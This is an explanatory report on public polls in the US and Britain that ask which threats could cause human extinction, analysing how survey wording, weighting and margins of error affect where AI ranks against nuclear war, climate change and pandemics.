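# Public polls on which threats could cause human extinction

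## What do these polls ask, and whom do they ask?

Polling companies and research groups, most of them in the United States and Britain, ask members of the public what could cause human extinction or how likely they think it is. They usually survey one or two thousand adults online. The threats they ask about tend to be nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid impact and artificial intelligence (AI), along with a few more unusual ones, such as an alien invasion.

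Pollsters were asking these questions before the current interest in AI. YouGov's *Human extinction 2022*, a British survey by an online polling company, included robots and artificial intelligence in its list of threats. Polling on AI became more common in 2023. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group updated until January 2024, lists 45 American surveys on AI of all kinds, more than half of them from 2023.

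Three events explain most of the rush. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a halt of at least six months in work on certain large AI systems. YouGov was asking Americans about it by 3 April. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included prominent AI researchers and executives. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Rethink Priorities, a think tank, had a poll on that sentence under way by 2 June. The statement prompted the public to compare AI with other threats, as polls that list several threats do.

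### Extinction and catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that to cause it, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

A catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without causing extinction. Scholars set different thresholds for the term. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Forecasters often add a time limit, counting disasters that kill 10% of people within five years. The meaning of "existential risk" also varies. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a 2022 US law that limits the phrase to human extinction, while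 many academics also apply it to a permanent collapse that leaves people alive.

The difference matters most for nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate of more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, but considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. A respondent who chooses nuclear war from a list of extinction threats may be thinking of deaths on that scale without having considered whether anyone would survive.

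Most polls do not define extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an American survey from August of that year, asks about "human extinction" without explaining the term. Other pollsters use looser language. AI Impacts' catalogue includes questions on whether AI poses "a danger to humanity", could "risk humankind's future" or might bring "a breakdown in human civilization". A person could say yes to any of these without expecting extinction, so the figures do not belong in one series.

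Many questions also lack a time limit. The August 2025 poll sets none, and neither did the AI question in a YouGov poll of April 2023. Someone who takes such a question literally could reasonably answer "very likely", because the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, pointed out that YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. Elsey and Moss therefore asked about the next 10 years and the next 50. Other surveys use the next 100 years, or the year 2100.

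### Five kinds of question

Pollsters might ask about extinction to learn how people rank threats, how probable they think extinction is, or whether a threat comes to mind at all. No single question format measures all three well.

In rating questions, respondents judge each threat separately. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", without asking about any other threat. Within days, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about AI and eight other threats. Respondents first said how likely each threat was, with "impossible" as one option, and then how concerned they were about those they had not ruled out. Such ratings show how respondents rank the threats and roughly how likely or concerning they find each one. "Somewhat likely" is imprecise, since one person may mean 5% by it and another 40%. "Concerned"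 is even less precise because, as Elsey and Moss observed, people could take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

YouGov's tracking polls usually ask respondents to pick up to three threats. In August 2025, YouGov listed eleven causes and asked respondents which were "the most likely to cause human extinction", telling them to "select up to three". The 2022 British survey used the same wording, which makes it easier to compare results over time and between countries. The format is good for ranking threats but nearly useless for measuring how likely respondents think extinction is, because someone who thinks it is almost impossible can still pick three causes, as can someone who expects it within a decade. The answers also don't record a threat that a respondent would rank fourth.

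The results also depend on which threats are listed. The August 2025 version had one entry for nuclear war, while the rating poll of April 2023 had separate entries for nuclear weapons and world war. The number of threats people choose also affects the percentages. If one sample chooses two on average and another chooses three, every percentage in the second will tend to be higher, whatever people believe.

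Some polls make people choose a single threat. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans, "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" The options included nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid impact, a pandemic and AI. This format records only first choices, so it can badly understate a threat that many people rank second. When a reader compared the poll's figures with forecasters' estimates, Rethink Priorities conceded that a threat nearly everybody ranked second would look negligible.

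An open question gives respondents no list to choose from. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. This is the best test of awareness, because people can't name a threat they have never heard of. But it misses dangers that people would call likely if an interviewer raised them, and it doesn't measure how high people think the risk is. Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories. Elsey and Moss sorted them first with a language model and then checked the results by hand. They counted "robots" as AI but put "technology" on its own in a separate category. A different rule would have produced a different figure for AI.

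Only questions that ask for a probability give a number for how likely people think extinction is. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by the year 2100. Such answers are somewhat less precise than they look. Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what the percentages imply, and that the wording and the available answers could easily sway them. To help respondents, some researchers explain the scale first. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which dealt with a different subject, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely as not and that 0% means it will certainly never happen. Other researchers have people complete the phrase "1 in X" or choose from a few ready-made figures. Summaries also need care, because a minority of very high answers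 can pull the average far above the typical answer.

Whatever the format, earlier questions in a survey can influence the answers to later ones. The AI-only question of 3 April 2023 followed one about the open letter, so respondents had just read the phrase about profound risks. YouGov's *The Rapture* puts the familiar pick-up-to-three question right after one on whether anyone has ever known when the world will end, so respondents already have the apocalypse in mind.

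### Who answers

The August 2025 poll used a typical method. YouGov interviewed 1,128 US adult citizens online between 14 and 16 August, drawing them from its opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. Unlike a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, this method excludes anyone who has not joined the panel.

Pollsters partly correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population. If a sample has too few young men, each young man in it counts for more than one person. YouGov weighted on gender, age, race, education, region, party identification, voter registration, and past turnout and vote. The weights averaged one and ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person counted for about a twentieth as much as the average respondent and another for about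 five times as much.

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. A margin of error conventionally describes the variation due to random sampling. If a pollster repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. For a simple random sample of 1,128 people and an answer near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,128), or about 2.9 points. Weighting adds to the uncertainty because some people's answers count more than others'. A standard correction divides the sample size by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, here 1 + 0.851², or 1.72. This leaves an effective sample of about 654 people, for which the same formula gives 3.8 points.

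The margin of error is largest for answers near 50%. For an answer that 15% of people give, it shrinks to about 2.7 points, so the order of two threats a point apart is still uncertain. Subgroups have much larger margins, close to 7 points for the 216 respondents aged 65 or over, even before correcting for weighting.

These calculations treat the panel as if it were a random sample. That works only if people on the panel think like people off it who share their age, education, vote and so on. If people who enjoy online surveys also use AI tools more than their neighbours do, for example, the weights YouGov lists would not correct for the difference, and the published margin of error would not account for it.

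Rethink Priorities recruits from Prolific, another online pool, and handles the problem with poststratification. For its April 2023 poll, Elsey and Moss fitted a statistical model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place. They used the model to predict an answer for each combination of these traits, such as Democratic women in Ohio in their thirties with a degree. They then averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of Americans with that combination. The published percentages are therefore national estimates, not raw counts of the 2,444 people in the sample.

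They also weighted the results by how often people use the internet, to check whether an overly online sample was distorting them, and found little change. No online poll can reach the roughly 7% of US adults who never use the internet, but a group that small would need extremely different views to change the totals much. Separately, AI Impacts cautions that Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda" and may decide whether to release a survey based on the results.

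People can misunderstand a poll question however small the margin of error is. The poll of 3 April 2023 had 20,810 respondents, which would give a margin of about 0.7 points for a simple random sample. But each respondent had to decide what "concerned" meant, and interviewing another 20,000 would only measure the same mixture of interpretations more precisely. Some people also form an opinion only when a survey asks for one, and some barely try. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of such dangers, calls its own open question "a rough measurement method" in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). It reports that some participants didn't take all the questions seriously, and that some gave answers that plainly contradicted each other.

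## Where do Americans rank AI among the threats?

Nuclear war has come first in every poll since 2023 that asked Americans to compare causes of human extinction. AI's rank depends on the question. In April 2023, it ranked fifth of nine threats when people were asked how concerned they were about each, seventh of the same nine when they were asked how likely each was, and last of five in a poll that allowed only one choice. In 2025 it ranked fifth of eleven, then seventh six weeks later. But whenever the question was about likelihood, AI ranked below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid impact, which were on every list.

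AI ranked low before ChatGPT too, though in a survey about lesser harms than extinction. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, published a survey in 2019 in which 2,000 US adults each judged five global risks, drawn at random from a list of fifteen. They defined a global risk as one that could have a "significant negative impact" on at least 10% of the world's population, and asked how likely each was within ten years. According to the tables in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, 28% gave "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence" a chance of 60% or more, compared with 63% for natural disasters and 62% for large cyberattacks. Only synthetic biology ranked lower, at 26%. AI also had the smallest share of people expecting severe or catastrophic damage if the harm occurred, at 35%, compared with 69% for weapons of mass destruction.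 Those weapons ranked third from last on likelihood, at 33%, so people evidently thought them terrible but not especially likely to be used within a decade. A ranking of ten-year harms is therefore a poor guide to how the same people would rank causes of extinction.

### Concern and likelihood, April 2023

Between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. It compiled the list partly from answers to an earlier open-ended question. The table shows the share who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause and the share who said it was at least somewhat likely.

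| Threat | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| A pandemic | 53% | between 44% and 62% |
| Climate change | 52% | between 44% and 62% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% | between 44% and 62% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

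The three ranges follow from the order YouGov reported. Nuclear weapons, world war and an act of God had the highest likelihood figures, and AI came just ahead of the inability to have children. Pandemics, climate change and asteroids must therefore lie between AI and an act of God. Elsey and Moss, who used the same results, also note that AI scored below asteroid impacts. The order alone doesn't show how far below, and AI could be almost level with the threat above it.

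AI ranks seventh by likelihood but fifth by concern because an act of God and an asteroid impact drop below it. The gap between likelihood and concern is widest for an act of God, which 62% called likely but only 42% were concerned about. At least 20% of the sample therefore thought it likely without being concerned. Some of them may not dread it. When YouGov asked Americans in September 2025 how thinking about the end of the world made them feel, 17% chose "scared", 9% "excited" and 22% both equally, while 52% chose neither. Others may have read "act of God" as insurers use it, to mean any natural disaster.

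Asteroids probably score lower on concern than on likelihood for a different reason. The likelihood question set no time limit, and respondents had just estimated the chance of humanity ending within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years. Someone thinking of a million years could consider an asteroid strike likely without worrying about it. For AI, the likelihood and concern figures are nearly the same. People may expect the danger from AI within their lifetimes, or think governments and companies could still prevent it, but YouGov didn't ask for reasons.

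YouGov didn't ask people how concerned they were about threats they had called impossible, but this probably matters less. Only 10% had said AI could not cause human extinction, so leaving them out could hardly have lowered the concern figure for AI.

The 46% for AI matches the result of YouGov's AI-only poll of 20,810 people a few days earlier. Respondents to the nine-threat poll were more concerned about four other threats than about AI.

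AI ranks fifth, 6 points behind climate change and 4 points ahead of an act of God. If people's answers about one threat were unrelated to their answers about another, the margin of error on either gap would be a little over 4 points for a simple random sample of 1,000. So the gap between AI and climate change is probably real, while AI's lead over an act of God is borderline.

Respondents' answers about the nine threats were strongly related. YouGov reports that 10% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine and 17% about none. If concern about each threat were independent of concern about the others, multiplying the percentages shows that fewer than 1 person in 1,000 would be concerned about all nine and about 3 in 1,000 about none. Many respondents therefore seem to have a general level of worry that affects all their answers. People concerned about every threat raise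 all nine figures equally, and people concerned about none lower them equally, so the order of the threats depends only on the other 73%, at least if "very" and "somewhat" concerned count as the same answer. But people who worry about threats in general do raise the percentage concerned about AI, whatever they think of AI in particular.

### One choice, April 2023

On 14 April 2023, three days after YouGov finished its poll, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 US adults which threat was most likely to cause human extinction. They estimate that 42% of the public would pick nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, the lowest share among the five specific threats. A reader's comment below the online version from Rethink Priorities lists the other two as climate change, at 27%, and an asteroid impact, at 9%. Together the five account for 90% of answers.

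AI clearly ranks last. It is 4 points behind pandemics, and with samples of this size, the margin of error on that gap would be about 1.4 points if the sample were random. The statistical adjustment would have to widen that margin greatly to put the order in doubt. The order of asteroids and pandemics is uncertain because they are only one point apart.

Among the five threats that both polls covered, AI ranks last for likelihood in both. YouGov's full list, on which AI came fifth of nine, had two entries for war and several causes that Elsey and Moss left out. In YouGov's ratings of concern, AI ranks fourth of the five shared threats, ahead of asteroids.

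That agreement also partly answers the worry that a single-choice question hides a threat many people rank second. YouGov's respondents could call all nine threats very likely, yet fewer called AI likely than any of the other four. But a single-choice question does mislead about the size of the gaps between threats. Only 8% chose a pandemic first, though over half of YouGov's sample were at least somewhat concerned about one. On its own, the 8% could suggest that Americans had stopped caring about pandemics three years after COVID-19 arrived.

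The reader who listed the figures compared them with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Their order was almost the reverse of the public's, with AI first instead of last. The forecasters gave AI a 46% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and climate change 7%. Rethink Priorities objected to comparing the percentages directly, because a forecaster's probability is not the same as the share of people who choose an answer, and because many catastrophes fall short of extinction. But it accepted that the difference in order might be meaningful.

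### Up to three choices, 2025

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of eleven possible causes of human extinction. It asked 1,101 others the same question from 25 to 27 September, in a poll about the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful to heaven before the end of the world.

| Threat | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
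| Global warming / climate change | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor / asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots / artificial intelligence | 16% | 12% |
| An extreme seismic event (volcano / tsunami) | 15% | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% |
| A solar flare | 7% | 9% |
| A zombie apocalypse | 3% | 2% |
| An alien invasion | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 5% | 7% |
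| Don't know | 10% | 14% |

Respondents who named at least one threat chose about 2.3 on average in August and 2.4 in September, so this difference can't explain much of the change in results between the two months.

AI was fifth in August, but the published margin of error doesn't settle how firm that is, because AI's place depends on the gaps between pairs of percentages from the same people. Suppose a share *p* of respondents chose AI, a share *q* chose another threat, and a share *b* chose both. Anyone who chose both adds one to each side and leaves the gap unchanged. The margin of error on the gap is

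1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − 2*b* − (*q* − *p*)²) ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the effective sample size of about 654. YouGov doesn't publish *b*, but setting it to zero gives the widest possible margin. For asteroids and AI, that is 1.96 × √((0.22 + 0.16 − 0.06²) ÷ 654), or 4.7 points. Asteroids led by 6. Even on the least favourable assumption, then, more Americans would have chosen asteroids than AI. Pandemics, 10 points ahead with a margin of at most 4.9, are clearer still.

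The order below AI is much less certain. AI's 1-point lead over a seismic event is well within the margin of error of up to 4.3 points, so the two are effectively tied. Its 4-point lead over a religious apocalypse is about equal to the widest margin, so that order is also uncertain, particularly as YouGov rounds its figures to whole numbers. Its 5-point lead over the bees dying out is just outside the margin. Solar flares, zombies and aliens are well behind. AI can fairly be placed somewhere from fifth to seventh in the August poll, below four threats that respondents chose more often and above a handful that they rarely chose.

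In YouGov's September poll, AI fell 4 points from August to 12% and ranked seventh, behind seismic events at 15% and a religious apocalypse at 14%. The drop is weak evidence that concern about AI fell, because the margin of error on a change between the two polls is about 3.8 points at these levels, so the drop is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. The September release also began with ten questions about religion and the end of the world. If these influenced the answers, the obvious sign would be a jump for a religious apocalypse, which rose by only 2 points. Other influences are harder to check because YouGov left 66 questions out of its August release and 77 out of the September one.

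Averaging the two polls gives 15% for a seismic event, 14% for AI and 13% for a religious apocalypse. These are too close for it to matter much which ranks fifth. Asteroids average between 23% and 24%, more than 9 points ahead of AI. So in this format, Americans rank AI level with volcanoes and tsunamis, and well behind asteroid strikes, which astronomers consider extremely rare.

### How far behind is AI?

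The polls agree much more on AI's rank than on how far it trails the top threat. In YouGov's April 2023 likelihood ratings, 63 people called AI a likely cause of extinction for every 100 who said the same of nuclear weapons. In August 2025, 29 people chose AI for every 100 who chose nuclear war. In the single-choice poll, the figure was about 10.

Most of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. The fewer threats people may choose, the more often they pick nuclear war over a middling threat like AI. The two polls of April 2023 are the best example, because they took place within a week of each other and opinion must have changed little in that time.

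We can't tell from the American polls whether fear of AI rose or fell between 2023 and 2025, because the questions differed. Fear would seem to have quadrupled if we compared the 4% of April 2023 with the 16% of August 2025, and to have fallen sharply if we started from the 44% instead. Only the August and September polls of 2025 used the same question and the same list, and they were six weeks apart.

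### Polls from 2026

The September 2025 poll appears to be the latest in which Americans ranked AI against other causes of extinction, so the ranking doesn't reflect any AI news from 2026.

Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June said AI was likely to cause humanity's extinction. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. The same month, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

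The YouGov figures are the best evidence of a change, because they compare similar groups over time. They make it plausible that AI would now rank higher by concern than it did in 2023, when it was fifth, 6 points behind climate change. But if liberals have also become more worried about nuclear war or climate change, AI could have gained 19 points among them and still rank fifth.

Separate polls don't give a reliable ranking of AI against climate change. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, a quarter of Americans said that climate change was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction, close to Jain's 27% for AI. In August 2025, however, people chose climate change twice as often as AI. Jain's figure is for registered voters and YouGov's is for Americans in general, and the surveys asked their questions in different settings. Both figures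 are also far below those of April 2023, when 44% called extinction from AI likely and at least as many said so of climate change. Differences between surveys may account for much of that drop. If they can move a figure by nearly 20 points, a gap of 2 points between surveys can't show which threat ranks higher.

One 2026 survey does place AI above climate change, though it wasn't about extinction. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a report by the American business-news programme Marketplace, describes that year's survey of fears by Chapman University in California. Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money. Someone can fear losing a job to AI more than climate change and still think climate change is more likely to cause human extinction. Nobody can say whether AI has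 also moved up among the perceived causes of extinction until a pollster repeats one of the earlier lists.

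## Where do Britons rank AI, and how has that changed since 2016?

YouGov first asked British adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list in September 2016, and has repeated the question at least four times since. Nuclear war came first every time. The share choosing AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023, when AI ranked somewhere between fourth and sixth.

| Date of interviews | Adults surveyed | Nuclear war | Climate change | A pandemic | AI |
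|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 September 2016 | 1,581 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% |
| 21–23 January 2022 | 1,747 | 43% | 42% | 30% | 7% |
| Early 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | – | 61% | 41% | little changed | 7% |
| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 2,076 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| 20–21 January 2025 | 2,225 | about two thirds | – | – | – |

Some of the dates and sample sizes come from a catalogue of British polls on religion, which presumably includes these surveys because one of the options is a religious apocalypse. *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* (Field, 2016) records them for the first survey. *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency plans* (Field, 2023) and *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) cover the last two.

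Changes over time in these polls are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. If YouGov's panel is unusually worried about technology, for example, that should raise the figure for AI by a similar amount each time. The list of threats included a zombie outbreak in 2016 but not in January 2022. Only 2% had chosen it, so removing it can't have mattered much.

AI ranked no higher than eighth in 2016. Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* lists seven more popular choices, including an extreme seismic event, the bees dying out and a solar flare. In the January tables from YouGov (2022), AI tied with solar flares for seventh of ten threats, behind asteroids (25%), seismic events (23%), bees dying out (16%) and the three leading threats.

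AI's exact rank in 2023 is less clear. YouGov (2023) reported that AI was the only cause chosen by more people than in early 2022. About 16% chose bees in early 2022, so AI had probably overtaken that cause by 2023. Asteroids and seismic events could have ranked above or below AI.

AI rose a lot relative to nuclear war between 2016 and 2023. For every 100 Britons who chose nuclear war, 13 chose AI in 2016, 11 just after the invasion of Ukraine and 31 in 2023. The American figure for August 2025 was 29. The 2023 British results were similar to the 2025 American ones, with nuclear war on 55% in both countries and AI on 17% in Britain and 16% in the US. Elsey and Moss surveyed Britons in 2024 without giving them a list of threats, and noted that the threats came out in much the same order as in YouGov's results.

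Nuclear war ranks first partly because of how the list divides the threats. In January 2022, YouGov also asked whether extinction was more likely to result from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. 51% chose an environmental cause and 27% chose technology. On the list, people who fear environmental causes spread their choices over climate change, asteroids, volcanoes, bees and solar flares, while most of those who fear technology choose nuclear war.

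### Nuclear war and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a month after the January survey. When YouGov repeated the question, 61% chose nuclear war, up from 43%. YouGov published the result on 10 March, so the rise took less than seven weeks. The percentages for the other causes changed little.

That jump didn't push other threats down, because many people had previously chosen fewer than the three threats allowed. In January, respondents who named at least one threat chose about 2.4 on average, and another 14% answered "don't know". On balance, people seem to have added nuclear war to their answers without dropping climate change or a pandemic.

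The invasion plausibly made nuclear war more likely in the near future. But the question has no time limit, and a few weeks of news should hardly change anyone's view of what will cause human extinction, which could be thousands of years away. The 18-point jump suggests that many respondents were thinking about the next few years, or about whatever was in the news.

By mid-2023 the share of Britons choosing nuclear war had fallen to 55%, still 12 points above its level before the invasion. Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, reports that about two thirds chose it in January 2025. Shawcroft is vice-chair of London CND, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament and so has a reason to stress the result. The account is also imprecise, giving the 2023 figure as "just over 50%", but rounding could hardly explain a rise of around 10 points.

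Shawcroft adds that Londoners were almost as worried about climate change as about nuclear war, and that supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK thought an asteroid strike more likely than climate change to end humanity. Shawcroft's account gives no figure for AI, so nuclear war may have gained because fewer people chose AI, or because people left fewer choices unused, as in 2022.

The series doesn't seem to include a 2026 survey, but nuclear war might well score even higher in one. After Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, YouGov found that 53% of Britons thought another world war was likely within five to ten years, up 12 points from April 2025.

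### AI's rise by 2023

AI's rise from 7% to 17% is far too large to be sampling error. With simple random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2 points. The earlier rise, from 5% to 7%, is borderline by the same test, so AI's standing may barely have changed between 2016 and 2022.

YouGov must be comparing with the survey taken just after Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it calls AI the only cause to have gained. Compared with January 2022, nuclear war gained 12 points and AI gained 10. Each increase followed dramatic news about that threat.

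Some of the people who newly chose AI may have dropped another threat to do so. Between the post-invasion survey and 2023, the share choosing nuclear war fell by 6 points, climate change by 3 and pandemics by about 1, which together match AI's 10-point gain. The match could be a coincidence, since the shares for less popular threats may have changed too. But if people did swap one threat for another, AI could have gained those points without anyone coming to think extinction more likely.

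The surveys can't show whether the increase found in 2023 was a lasting change that began with ChatGPT or a brief reaction to headlines the week interviews began. They began on 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, which newspapers covered widely. ChatGPT and the open letter of March had also appeared since the previous survey.

Some evidence suggests that Britons' association of AI with extinction was more than a very brief reaction. In the spring of 2023, YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, and 17% said its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported almost the same figures that autumn, at 18% and 50%. However, that article appeared in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit,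 when warnings were back in the news.

More recent British polls suggest that worry about AI remains widespread. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The headline of a September 2026 YouGov article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that worry is growing. Neither the poll result nor the headline shows how AI ranks against other causes of extinction.

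### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Frightening events do not always change these figures. The share of Britons who chose a pandemic was 27% in September 2016 and 30% in January 2022, after almost two years of COVID-19. YouGov describes the difference as within the margin of error. Climate change gained 11 points over the same period.

Two surveys more than five years apart could easily miss a peak. The share choosing a pandemic may have risen sharply in the spring of 2020, when nobody knew how deadly the virus would be, and fallen back once vaccines arrived. For nuclear war, the follow-up survey came within weeks of the invasion, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable.

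Still, COVID-19 could have pushed opinion both ways. It showed that a new disease can spread across the world in months, and that humanity can survive one. In January 2022, YouGov asked whether the response to the pandemic had changed people's confidence that humanity would survive a threat of extinction. Confidence had fallen for 25% and risen for 19%, while 45% reported no change. Opposite reactions of similar size would leave the total roughly unchanged.

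The flat total may also hide a change among older people, who were at greatest risk from the virus. Curtis (2016) reported in *Brits agree with Donald Trump* that 18% of the young chose a pandemic, compared with 26% to 32% in the older age groups. In January 2022 the figure was again 18% among those aged 18 to 24, but 38% among those aged 65 or over, at least 6 points more than in 2016. With only a few hundred people in each age group, that increase is about as large as chance could produce.

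### Who wants a contingency plan?

YouGov also asked whether the government should be "developing realistic contingency plans" for each threat. Far more people want a plan for AI than choose it as a likely cause of extinction. The 2016 figures below for threats other than AI are calculated from the changes YouGov reported, so they could be off by a percentage point.

| Threat | Want a plan, 2016 | Want a plan, January 2022 | Want a plan, 2023 | Chose it as a likely cause of extinction, 2023 |
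|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 76% | 79% | 88% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 73% | 84% | 87% | 29% |
| Climate change | 75% | 81% | 82% | 38% |
| AI | 27% | 43% | 64% | 17% |

The gap exists partly because respondents could ask for a plan for every threat on the list but could name only three likely causes of extinction.

People can also want a plan for a threat without expecting it to cause extinction. Whether a plan is worthwhile depends on how likely the threat is, how much harm it could do, what the plan would cost and whether it would help. In January 2022, 72% of Britons wanted a plan for the bees dying out, though only 16% had chosen that as a likely cause of extinction. A collapse in bee numbers could ruin harvests without killing everyone, and a government could do something about it.

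Support for a pandemic plan rose by 11 points between 2016 and January 2022, but the share of people who thought a pandemic likely to end humanity barely changed. COVID-19 had given people a good reason, unrelated to extinction, to want better preparation.

For AI, too, the two measures rose at different times. Between 2016 and January 2022, support for a plan rose by 16 points, the largest increase for any threat, while the share choosing AI as a cause of extinction rose by only 2 points. Well before ChatGPT was released, then, many Britons had come to think AI was dangerous enough to need a plan, but they didn't rank it among the most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov didn't ask what sort of AI disaster respondents had in mind, and the 64% in 2023 could include people worried about job losses or cyberattacks.

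The 64% who wanted a plan for AI matched the share for seismic events and slightly exceeded the 62% for asteroids. But in a separate survey, YouGov found that 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

YouGov found that support for a nuclear plan rose by 8 points to 87% after the invasion of Ukraine, while support for the other plans did not rise. By 2023, the share naming nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction had fallen by 6 points, but support for a nuclear plan was 88%.

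### Extinction within a lifetime

Few Britons expect a human extinction event in their lifetime. In January 2022, 9% thought one was likely (2% very likely and 7% somewhat likely), and 57% thought it very unlikely. YouGov found no increase in 2023, with the share who thought it likely staying between 9% and 11% while the figure for AI more than doubled.

In the 2023 sample, 17% chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, but at most 11% thought an extinction event from any cause was likely in their lifetime. At least 6% must therefore have chosen AI without thinking extinction likely in their lifetime. For nuclear war, the same subtraction gives at least 44%. Curtis pointed out in 2016 that people can think a meteor is the most likely way for humanity to end without expecting one soon.

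Among people aged 18 to 24, 13% expected an extinction event, compared with 4% of those aged 65 or over. Younger people may be more pessimistic, but they also have more years ahead of them, so the two groups should give different answers even if they agree about the danger in any given year.

In the same January 2022 survey, only 3% said humans would die out in less than 100 years, but three times as many thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime. These answers aren't fully consistent, since hardly any adult will live another 100 years. Some respondents may have imagined a disaster that strikes within decades but takes centuries to kill everyone. Others may have called an event "somewhat likely" while thinking its chance was well below half. And the 27% who didn't know how long humanity would last could give any answer about their own lifetime without contradicting themselves.

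Britons became slightly more pessimistic about human survival between 2016 and January 2022. The share who thought humans would never die out fell from 30% to 23%, while the share expecting extinction within 500 years rose from 10% to 15%. Growing uncertainty could explain most of the 7-point fall, since "don't know" answers rose by 6 points. YouGov also found that 31% of Conservative voters thought humans would never die out, compared with 17% of Labour voters.

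Expectations of disaster look much higher when the question is worded more loosely. Christian Today's *One in four Brits expect an apocalyptic disaster in their lifetime* describes an older YouGov poll in which nearly a quarter of 1,745 people thought such a disaster likely. An "apocalyptic disaster" can leave survivors, and many of those respondents may have expected to survive it.

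## Do people name AI when no list is offered?

Only a minority of people name AI when no list is offered. In summer 2024, about 9% of British adults named it when researchers asked them to write down three likely causes of human extinction. That was roughly half the share who had chosen it from a list a year earlier. In small American samples, the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

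An open question gives no hint that AI is an acceptable answer. Most people know of films such as *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, but to name AI they have to think of it within a minute or two, take it seriously enough to write it down, and rank it in the top three of the threats they think of.

### The British survey of 2024

Elsey and Moss recruited their 1,452 respondents through Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024. People learned the topic only after entering the survey, so those especially interested in extinction had no extra reason to join. The survey took about two minutes and asked for little besides respondents' backgrounds and the three causes, so earlier questions are unlikely to have reminded anyone of AI.

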